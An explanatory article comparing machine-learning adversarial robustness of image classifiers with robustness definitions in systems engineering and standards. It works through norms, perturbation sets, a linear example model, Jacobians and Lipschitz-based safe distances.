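# Robustness of machine-learning models to small input changes, compared with robustness in systems engineering

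## Terms for models, inputs and small changes

Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change. Machine-learning researchers usually call a trained model robust if small changes to its input do not spoil its output. Systems engineers use the word more broadly, for a whole system of sensors, software, machinery and operators that keeps working under invalid inputs, faults and stress. This section defines the terms for models and their inputs needed to compare the two uses, most of them through the example of a single photograph.

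Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern of noise computed from the network itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images, describes the change as invisible to a human. The change is also too small for an ordinary image file, which stores each brightness value as one of 256 levels. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the panda pattern moves each value by less than one level.

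Other networks share GoogLeNet's weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered randomly chosen photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see. AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture shown in the paper as "ostrich". The weakness was still present in 2026, when Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, reported on a network of standard design that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may shift each input value by up to 8/255 of its range.

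### A model as a function

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet classifiers commonly take 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. After rescaling, each number lies between 0 and 1. The list, written x, is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and pictures that look alike are usually close together in that space.

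The model is a function that takes such a point x and returns one score for each class, so an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 scores. Training sets the model's internal constants, called weights; after that, the weights stay fixed and only x varies. The usual decision rule, given in Chan's lecture slides (2020), assigns x to class i if that class's score is at least as high as every other class's score. Most networks also convert their scores into positive percentages that add up to 100. The confidence figures for the panda are percentages of this kind. The conversion keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label.

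The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie, so the margin there is zero. The label changes when x crosses this boundary. The margin is different from the distance between x and the boundary, which is a length in the space of inputs. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger but does not move the boundary.

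The gradient relates small changes in the input to changes in a model's scores. The gradient of a score at x lists, for each input value, the rate at which the score rises when that value rises a little and the others stay fixed. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest for a given straight-line distance. Following the gradient of the runner-up's score minus the leading class's score therefore reduces the margin between them quickly. For a short step, the change in a score is close to the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient entry times the change in that input. This approximation can fail over longer steps because the gradient of most models changes from place to place. Many networks are made of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification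 Attacks*, that such a network is piecewise linear: the input space is divided into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region and changes abruptly at its edge.

### Perturbations and norms

A perturbation is a change to an input, whether accidental, environmental or deliberate. Examples include sensor noise, fog on a lens and the pattern added to the panda image. If δ is the list of changes, with one number for each input value, the model receives x + δ instead of the original input x.

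Calling δ small requires a measure of its size, called a norm. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change to any one input value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. For two changes of 3 and 4, the maximum norm is 4 and the Euclidean norm is 5. If all n input values change by the same amount, the Euclidean norm is √n times the maximum norm, so the gap between the two widens as the number of inputs grows.

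A perturbation set contains all the changed inputs that a claim about robustness covers. Researchers usually define it by choosing a norm and a limit, often written ε, and including every x + δ for which the norm of δ is within the limit. The changed inputs must also be valid, so pixel values in a picture must stay between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues also mention sets of small rotations and shifts, and they say the choice of set is specific to the domain.

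One can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *DeepFool* (2015) presents a method for this, and in one of its examples a very small change to an image changes the label from "whale" to "turtle". The size of the smallest such perturbation is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the chosen norm. Some perturbation within a limit ε changes the label exactly when ε is greater than this distance.

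### A linear model with 10,000 inputs

Real networks are too large for arithmetic on paper. The following model is not, and it will serve as the standing example. It has two classes, A and B, and 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, which could be the pixels of a grey picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high. With only two classes, the label depends on the difference between the two scores, so a single number is enough:

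f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The label is A when f(x) is positive and B when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. Every weight w is either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of f is the list of weights, so it is the same at every point. The input under study has f(x) = 0.5, so its label is A and its margin is 0.5.

Such an input is easy to construct. Suppose that 5,000 weights are 0.01 and 5,000 are −0.01, and that each pixel has the value 0.51 where its weight is positive and 0.50 where it is negative. The positive terms add up to 25.5 and the negative ones to −25, so the score is 0.5. This score is a small difference between two large sums, and changing any single pixel from black to white changes it by only 0.01.

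A score of 0.5 is less borderline than this model's possible range of −50 to +50 suggests. If the pixel values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.29, and only about one picture in twelve would score at least 0.5 from the boundary, on either side.

Now change every input by 0.005, some up and some down. The largest change is 0.005, so the maximum norm of this perturbation is 0.005. The Euclidean norm is the root of 10,000 × 0.005², which is the root of 0.25, or 0.5. Quite different perturbations have the same Euclidean norm:

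| Perturbation | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 inputs change by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 100 inputs change by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| One input changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A viewer would hardly notice the change in the top row, since 0.005 is little more than one brightness level of an ordinary image file. The bottom row describes one conspicuous dot. The perturbation set for the limit 0.005 in the maximum norm is a cube around x, and the set for the limit 0.5 in the Euclidean norm is a ball around x. The cube lies inside the ball and touches its surface only at the corners. A claim about the ball therefore covers everything in the cube and many other changes, including the single dot.

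The size 0.005 is realistic for images. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County show a picture of a pig that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When 0.005 times a calculated noise pattern is added, the classifier labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence. The example's linearity is a bigger simplification. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets them wrong) because networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by computing where a network's linear regions begin and end along a line. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more region edges than a line in a random direction did. This is evidence against linearity as the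 explanation for deep networks, but it doesn't affect the argument for linear models, which have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones.

### What counts as small

Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, uses the two most common limits for images, a maximum norm of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit in this norm, but an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values. If all of them change by the full amount, the ImageNet perturbation has the larger Euclidean norm, about 6.1 compared with about 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

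Whether a change counts as small depends just as much on the task. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on handwritten digits, sixteen times the ImageNet limit, because each pixel records ink or no ink, so a shift of a quarter of the range leaves the digit easy to read. Medical images call for more care, since a faint spot on a scan can be what the radiologist is looking for. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which studies a network that reads computed-tomography scans, defines size by the same two norms but also requires that the perturbation not alter the perceptual or semantic content of the image.

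Neither norm measures how different two pictures look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of a picture is almost impossible to notice, yet it changes nearly every pixel value and has a large norm. Two pictures from different categories can also be a very small distance apart under these norms. The norms treat all pixels alike, while viewers care more about some, such as those along the edge of an object. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared p-norms, which include the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and the maximum norm (p = ∞), with the judgements of human subjects. No p-norm fitted those judgements, and neither did several other measures, including one based on a neural network's internal representation of images.

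Researchers still use norms because they are exact and quick to compute. The mismatch with perception weakens conclusions from passed tests more than conclusions from failed ones. If a model fails on an image within 0.005 of a clear photograph, something is wrong with the model, because no viewer would call the two pictures different. A model that passes the same test may still fail when the photograph is rotated by two degrees.

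Elsayed and colleagues stress that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible. In their experiment on people, they used changes of 32 brightness levels out of 255, and of 40 in one part, which anyone can see on a screen. They required only that a person with unlimited time would still name the same object. Their 38 subjects had about 63 milliseconds, and under that time limit the changes influenced which animal or vegetable they reported.

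### Average, worst case and consequence

The term "robustness" covers three separate questions: how much the output changes on average over the perturbations likely to occur, how much it changes at worst over the whole perturbation set, and what the surrounding system does with a wrong output.

Average performance depends on how often each kind of noise, blur or fog occurs, while worst-case performance depends only on which changes are in the set. Wong (2022), in the course notes *Adversarial*, observes that the settings can be the same in both cases and that only the measure of performance differs. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to keep the expected, or average, loss low, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong answers. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and looks for the δ that makes the loss as high as possible. Mądry and colleagues conclude that it is unsurprising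 when a model does well on average and badly in the worst case, because its training never involved the worst case.

Random noise and perturbations computed to cause errors can have very different effects on a classifier's accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations, with a typical change per pixel about one sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

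Neither number determines how much harm a wrong label does. A mislabelled picture is a nuisance in a photo album, but in a vehicle the same mistake may be harmless or fatal, depending on the other sensors, the checks between camera and brakes, and the time left for a driver to step in. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if adversarial examples could also fool the human brain, security research should perhaps turn from building robust models to designing systems that stay secure even though some of their components are not robust. Such a system has to cope with wrong labels from every source, because its other components receive the same label whether an attacker, a scratched lens or a software bug caused the error.

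## How engineering and machine learning define robustness

The word "robust" ordinarily describes both systems that ignore a change to their input and systems that react to one. A robust classifier should still label a photograph of a panda "panda" after someone adds faint noise to it. Robust flight software should reject a reading of minus 40,000 metres from a broken altitude sensor and use another source.

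### Engineering definitions

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, starts from the software engineering glossary of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers. The glossary defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment puts it under stress. For an invalid input, the correct response is whatever the specification prescribes, which may be an error message or a safe shutdown, so the output can differ completely from the normal one.

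DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, similarly defines robustness as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Testers check it by feeding the software out-of-range values, starting it under abnormal conditions and trying to trigger state changes that the requirements forbid.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. A system is dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than its users can accept. An external fault originates outside the system's boundary, whether by accident or malice, and a vulnerability is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. In these terms, an adversarial example is an external fault, and the classifier's excessive reaction to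 it is the vulnerability.

Manufacturing has its own definition of robustness, which goes back to the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi. In his sense, a design is robust if the product's performance varies little under noise, meaning everything the designer cannot control or does not want to pay to control, such as uneven materials, wear and temperature. The usual example is a 1950s tile factory whose kiln heated unevenly, so the tiles came out in different sizes. The engineers kept the kiln as it was and changed the clay mixture until tile size depended much less on temperature.

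Taguchi put a price on deviations with the loss k(y − m)², where y is the measured value, m is the target and k is a cost factor. The average loss has two parts:

average loss = k × [variance of y + (mean of y − m)²]

Suppose the target is 100 millimetres. A process that always produces tiles of 97 millimetres has no variance, but its average loss is 9k. A process that averages 100 millimetres with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres has a lower average loss, 4k, even though its output varies.

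### Machine-learning definitions

Zhang and colleagues carry the IEEE definition over to machine learning. They write E(S) for the correctness of a system S, which is the probability that its answer on future data is the true one, and measure robustness as

r = E(S) − E(S′)

where S′ is the same system after a disturbance to any of its components: the data, the learning program or the software framework. Since r is a loss of correctness, a value near zero is good. The definition covers much more than altered pixels. A rounding error in the framework would also qualify.

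For adversarial robustness, which they treat as a subcategory, they give two narrower formulas. Let h(x) be the model's output for the input x, ε the limit on the perturbation and τ the largest permitted change in the output:

- Local robustness at x: h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- Global robustness: |h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ τ for every pair x, x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the chosen norm. Local robustness applies to one photograph and its perturbation set, and global robustness to all possible inputs.

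The global formula needs the tolerance τ because no classifier that uses more than one label can keep its label unchanged around every input. If a picture with label A is blended into one with label B in steps no larger than ε, two neighbouring pictures in the sequence must have different labels. Scores can change gradually, so a global limit on their change is reasonable.

The linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01 is globally robust but not locally robust at every input. If each input changes by at most 0.001, the score changes by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1 for any picture, so the model is globally robust for ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.1. It is also locally robust at the input with a score of 0.5, because the score cannot fall below 0.4. It is not locally robust at a mid-grey picture with a score of 0.05, because a perturbation of the same size can lower the score to −0.05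 and change the label from A to B.

Both formulas take for granted that the input changes and the prediction should stay as it was. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, turn these assumptions into choices that anyone who makes a robustness claim has to state. The target, T, is what must stay stable. The modifier, M, is what changes. The domain, D, is the range of changes that the claim covers, and the tolerance, α, is the largest acceptable change in the target. The target is robust if

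d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D

where Tₘ is the target after someone sets the modifier to m, and d measures the distance between the two states of the target. Nobody has to carry out the changes. It is enough that the target would stay within the tolerance if they happened.

In the panda example, the target is the label, the modifier is the input, the domain is the perturbation set and the tolerance is zero. A hospital with a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images might instead choose the model's accuracy as the target, the make of the scanner as the modifier, the scanners in use at neighbouring hospitals as the domain, and a loss of two percentage points as the tolerance. The target can also be the explanation that accompanies a prediction. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a larger tolerance for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers than for a model that supports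 clinical decisions.

Their definition is based on the worst case, so a single bad change in the domain refutes a claim of robustness. They contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which weight each scenario by its probability and so can look reassuring when a disastrous scenario is rare.

### An unchanged prediction and a correct one

A model that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust at every input and for every ε. It also does well on the measure r. On a test set with ten equally frequent classes, it is right 10% of the time before and after any change to the pictures, so r = 0. A good classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% looks worse, with an r of 10 percentage points. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this result by first requiring good performance under training conditions. They treat robustness as relative to a starting state and see little point in analysing it for a model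 that already performs badly there.

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Let c(x) be the true label of x, and suppose an attacker changes x into a nearby input x′. The definitions differ in what they compare with the model's answer h(x′).

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Model that always answers "cat" | Model that is always right |
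|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | No attack succeeds | Attacks succeed wherever a change within the limit alters the true label |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Attacks succeed on every picture of something else, even with no change | Attacks succeed wherever a change within the limit alters the true label |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Attacks succeed on every picture of something else, and on cats that a change within the limit turns into something else | No attack succeeds |

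The three definitions agree if the model classifies x correctly and no change within the limit alters the true label. Both conditions hold for the panda. The second can fail for a handwritten 3 if the perturbation set is large enough to include closing its open side, which turns it into an 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is correct, but it has failed under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it would fail by still answering "3".

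A model can also appear much more robust under one definition than under another. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for inputs that are random strings of bits, and for rules that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. The size of a perturbation is the number of bits the attacker flips. Suppose the true rule depends on 10 bits, and the learned rule requires those 10 and 90 irrelevant ones. In a random string, about half of these 100 bits are 0, so the model answers "no", and an attacker has to flip about 50 bits to change the answer. The model is therefore very robust by the prediction-change definition.

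An attacker needs far fewer flips to cause an error. Setting the 10 relevant bits to 1 is enough, and takes about five flips on average. The true answer is then "yes", but the model still answers "no" because some of the 90 irrelevant bits are 0. The model is wrong because it is not sensitive enough to a change that matters. The paper's general theorem implies that the average distance to an error is at most 11 flips for rules of these sizes. The example is plausible because FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces similarly overlong rules for many true rules.

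Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for these reasons, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to know the true label of every altered input. Testers often have no independent source of correct answers to compare with a model's output, which Zhang and colleagues call the oracle problem. Researchers therefore use the original label instead. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, compares h(x′) with c(x) and so follows the corrupted-instance definition. The model that always answers "cat" has a robust accuracy of only 10% on ten equally frequent classes. The measure is misleading, however, if the perturbation set contains changes that alter the true label, so researchers have to exclude those changes.

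Engineers face this difficulty less often where a specification defines the correct response to each kind of abnormal input, but no comparable document lists the correct label for every possible photograph.

### The ISO/IEC vocabulary and the EU AI Act

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a general vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, and a series on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 2 of the series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), follows another standard in treating robustness as one aspect of reliability. The draft of Part 3 (2025), which uses the terms in ISO/IEC 22989, describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Performance here means how well the system turns inputs into correct outputs, so an unchanged output is not enough for robustness.

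No system can meet this definition literally. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a domain without limits makes little sense, because every model performs worse under some conditions of use. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, examines the limits of any reasonable precise notion of robustness. The ISO/IEC draft presents its phrase as a general goal, then immediately narrows it by requiring organisations that assess robustness to document the intended operating domain and the unusual conditions that the assessment covers.

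The standards use "stability" and "sensitivity" for more specific properties. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 2 (2022) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. Notes to the definitions add that a stable network does not respond when the change is noise, and a sensitive one responds when the change is informative. On this reading, a good model needs both properties, and the rule with 90 irrelevant bits lacks sensitivity. The draft of Part 3 instead applies the word to outputs that stay within a given neighbourhood, or to changes in the model's confidence, when the input varies. In most machine-learning research, sensitivity is the amount by which the output changes for a given change of input, whether or not it should.

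ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft also distinguishes in-domain from out-of-domain robustness, using the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and rare technical words are difficult conditions inside the operating domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing with Austrian speakers can still show buyers what to expect if they use the system in Austria. Out-of-domain robustness also covers familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. If the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, a group of speakers that is 80% male can change the overall error rate even though neither kind of voice is new to the system.

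The Part 3 draft places adversarial robustness inside the operating domain, whereas Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. Its paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

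The Act therefore uses "robustness" in a sense close to the engineering one, and its "cybersecurity" covers much of what machine-learning researchers call robustness. Under this wording, a manufacturer who tests a camera's classifier with fog and dirt on the lens gathers evidence about robustness, while a search for the worst perturbation within 8/255 mainly provides evidence about cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two overlap because a model that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to attack, but that low robustness is only one cause of insecurity. An attacker can steal a model, for example, without making it misclassify anything.

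### The two traditions compared

| | Systems engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the disturbance enters | Inputs, including invalid ones; components; the environment | Usually a valid input to a trained model; in wider definitions also the data, the training program or the conditions of use |
| What has to be preserved | Correct function according to a specification, which may mean a different output | Usually the original label, or accuracy within a stated loss |
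| Who picks the disturbance | Requirements and standards list abnormal conditions; materials, weather and users supply the noise | A researcher sets the norm and the limit, and an attacker or a search algorithm picks the worst change within them |
| Average or worst case | Average loss in Taguchi's method; every listed condition in airborne software | Worst case for adversarial robustness; average accuracy for random noise and changed conditions |
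| Component or system | Both, with the emphasis on the service that the whole system delivers | Usually the model alone |

Both fields consider average and worst cases. They differ more clearly in what has to be preserved and in how much of the system is assessed. A system can be robust by the definition of Avizienis et al. even if its model fails every adversarial test, provided that other components catch the wrong labels. Conversely, a model can have excellent robust accuracy while the system around it crashes when the camera sends an empty file. The ISO/IEC draft has features of both approaches. It covers neural networks but allows a system to achieve robustness through organisational measures, for example by detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing control to an operator.

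### Engineers who also want small output changes

Robustness to small input changes matters for ordinary software as well as machine learning. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) argue that a program may return the right output for every input and yet change its output radically when a sensor reading contains a little noise. They therefore want programs to be not only correct but also robust, meaning that small perturbations have little effect on the output.

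This requirement has a weaker and a stronger version. A program is continuous if arbitrarily small changes to its input cause only arbitrarily small changes to its output. It is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a constant multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, of the change in its input. A program that computes eˣ is continuous but can magnify an error in x enormously, whereas a Lipschitz continuous program can magnify an error by no more than its Lipschitz constant.

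The software engineer David Parnas had argued that reliable software is hard to write because programs do not compute continuous functions. The main cause is the instruction "if this condition holds, do one thing, otherwise do another", because a tiny change can switch the program from one branch to the other. Chaudhuri and colleagues reply that the switch is harmless if both branches give the same result at the point where it occurs. For instance, the absolute value of x is x above zero and −x below it, and both are 0 at zero. Network units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero also meet this condition, so the scores of a network made from them change continuously. The final choice of a label does not meet it, because the output jumps directly from one label, such as "panda", to another, such as "gibbon".

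Sorting is an example of a robust program, although every classic sorting method is full of branches. If each number in a list changes by at most 1, each number in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 sorts to 1, 2, 3. If the original list changes to 2, 2, 3, the sorted list becomes 2, 2, 3, so only its first entry changes, by 1.

A route planner's shortest distance is robust to small changes in road length, but its chosen route is not. Suppose the best route is 10 kilometres long and the second best, on different roads, is 10.1. A diversion that adds 0.2 kilometres to the best route raises the shortest distance by only 0.1 kilometres but changes every road on the chosen route. If a network has N road segments and each changes in length by at most some amount, the shortest distance changes by at most N times that amount. The distance therefore has a Lipschitz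 constant of at most N, while the route has none. Similarly, a small input change can shift a classifier's scores only slightly and still change its label.

Some problems do not have continuous solutions. In the knapsack problem, a program chooses items with the greatest total value within a budget. If the budget is 10 and the only item costs 10 and is worth 100, the right answer is 100, but it drops to 0 if the price rises to 10.01. A correct program must make this jump, just as an always-right classifier must change its label where the true label changes, so requiring stability at these points would force errors.

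A sound program can also violate strict proportionality, because computers store most numbers with limited precision and the rounding introduces small jumps even where the intended function has none. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) therefore proposes a definition with a fixed allowance in addition to the Lipschitz constant. If the allowance is zero, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

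When software controls a physical process, robustness also depends on how the system behaves over time. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set two aims for such systems: bounded disturbances should have bounded effects, and the effects of an isolated disturbance should disappear over time. A drone that meets both aims drifts only a limited distance in a steady wind and returns to its course after a single gust. *RobTL* (2022) presents a formal language for such requirements. It likewise compares systems' whole behaviour over time, and the comparison can refer to different moments.

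The aim of bounded effects closely resembles global robustness with a tolerance. The formulas for local and global robustness do not express the aim of recovery, since they include neither time nor an earlier state of the system. This omission does not matter for a model that labels single photographs, because one picture does not affect the label of the next. But a drone's position depends on every command it has carried out, so an error in one camera frame can still affect its position several frames later.

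## Measuring how much an output changes with its input

Global robustness and the Lipschitz condition both limit how much an output can change when the input changes. Checking whether a particular model meets such a limit requires measuring that change. Measures can cover a single input or a whole region, and only some come with a guarantee.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For a classifier with ten classes and 3,072 inputs, J has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, and each row is the gradient of one class's score. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by approximately Jδ. The linear model with 10,000 inputs has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row containing the model's weights.

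A norm condenses the table into one number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J can multiply the Euclidean length of a perturbation. For the linear model, both norms equal √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

The two norms can differ when there are several outputs. J can stretch some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If one singular value is 10 and the rest are zero, both norms are 10. If a hundred singular values are 1 and the rest are zero, the Frobenius norm is 10 but the spectral norm is 1.

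*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, the singular values fall off quickly, so a few input directions account for most of the sensitivity. In a fourth encoder, Barlow Twins, the singular values are nearly equal.

The Frobenius norm describes the average effect of random noise. If every input receives independent noise with variance s², the expected squared change in the output is about s² times the squared Frobenius norm. In the linear model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per pixel therefore moves the score by about 0.005. Changing each pixel by 0.005 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight moves the score by 0.5, which is 100 times as far. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap between random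 and computed changes grows with the number of pixels.

### Jacobian norms and performance on new pictures

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) used the average-case measure to study why large networks often do better than small ones on new pictures. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the training pictures. They trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives signals from all units of the previous layer, on four image collections. For each network, they calculated the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test pictures. They compared this average with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training pictures and on new ones.

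In one set of experiments, the researchers trained pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. The gap was smaller when networks were trained on correct labels instead of random ones, when shifted copies of the training pictures were added, when units passed on positive numbers unchanged instead of levelling off, and when training used small batches instead of the whole collection at once. In all four comparisons, the network with the smaller gap also had the smaller Jacobian norm. When the researchers varied many settings at once, the norm and the gap still rose and fell together on every image collection.

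A model's sensitivity also varies from input to input. Novak and colleagues moved an input along a closed curve through three training digits and found that the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit. Along curves through random points, the norm stayed roughly constant. An average over random inputs would therefore be a poor estimate of sensitivity at realistic pictures.

The researchers also counted how many units switched on or off as a picture shifted sideways, which shows how often the network enters a new linear region. This count depended strongly on the number of units, so it did not work for comparing networks of different sizes.

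The Jacobian norm is less reliable for single pictures. Pictures with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified pictures had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Converting scores into probabilities can produce this pattern. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score difference. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.0001 when p is 99.99%, so a picture misclassified with high confidence can have a tiny Jacobian norm.

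The linear model shows the same effect. With a score of 0.5, the probability of A is 62%, and its gradient has a Euclidean norm of about 0.24. Multiplying all the weights by 20 raises the probability to 99.995% and lowers the norm to about 0.0009. The decision boundary does not move, so the smallest change that pushes the picture across it stays the same size.

Later work supports the link with generalisation but also shows its limits. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the finding to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. Sensitivity to random changes predicted the loss on test pictures even when measured before training, so it could help choose between network designs with little computation. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) reports that penalties during training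 lowered both the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap. Where the norm was small but the gap was large, the paper's theory suggests that the Jacobian no longer gave a good approximation of the network's Lipschitz constant.

All of this evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from image classification. Novak and colleagues advise caution about tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect small input changes to have little effect on the true answer.

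### Global and local Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region, whereas a Jacobian describes the model at one point. The global constant covers all possible inputs, and a local constant covers a smaller region, such as a ball around one picture. For the function x², the local constant is 0.2 between 0 and 0.1, and 2 between 0 and 1. The function has no finite global constant because its curve keeps getting steeper.

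For a model with one smoothly changing output, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm in the region, provided the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The norm used for the gradient depends on the norm used for the perturbation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the general rule. If the Euclidean norm measures the perturbation, it also measures the gradient. If the maximum norm measures the perturbation, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because the worst perturbation shifts every input by the full amount in its harmful direction.

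The linear model's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 in the Euclidean norm and 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 in the maximum norm.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe distance

A Lipschitz constant and a margin together give a distance within which the label cannot change. Let g be the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival class, let m be the value of g at the input x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Adding a perturbation δ can lower g by at most L‖δ‖, so

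g(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no perturbation smaller than m/L can make the rival class's score equal the chosen class's.

In the linear model, m is 0.5, so the safe distance is 0.5/1 = 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 0.5/100 = 0.005 in the maximum norm. Both figures are exact. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 against the sign of its weight produces a perturbation with these two norms, and it lowers the score by 0.5, which is just enough to reach the decision boundary. For a network whose gradient varies, the boundary may be much further away than m/L, but it cannot be nearer.

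Rescaling a classifier's scores changes the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor, so the ratio m/L stays the same. A small Lipschitz constant alone does not make a classifier robust, because its margins may be equally small.

With several classes, one can repeat the calculation for each rival and take the smallest distance. Often, however, only a constant K for the whole list of scores is available, with the list measured in the Euclidean norm. The difference between two scores can then change by up to √2 times the change in the list. For instance, if one score falls by 3, another rises by 3 and the rest stay fixed, the list moves by √18, or about 4.24, while the difference changes by 6. The label is therefore safe if

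‖δ‖ < m / (√2 × K)

where m is the margin over the runner-up. With a margin of 3 and K = 5, the safe distance is about 0.42.

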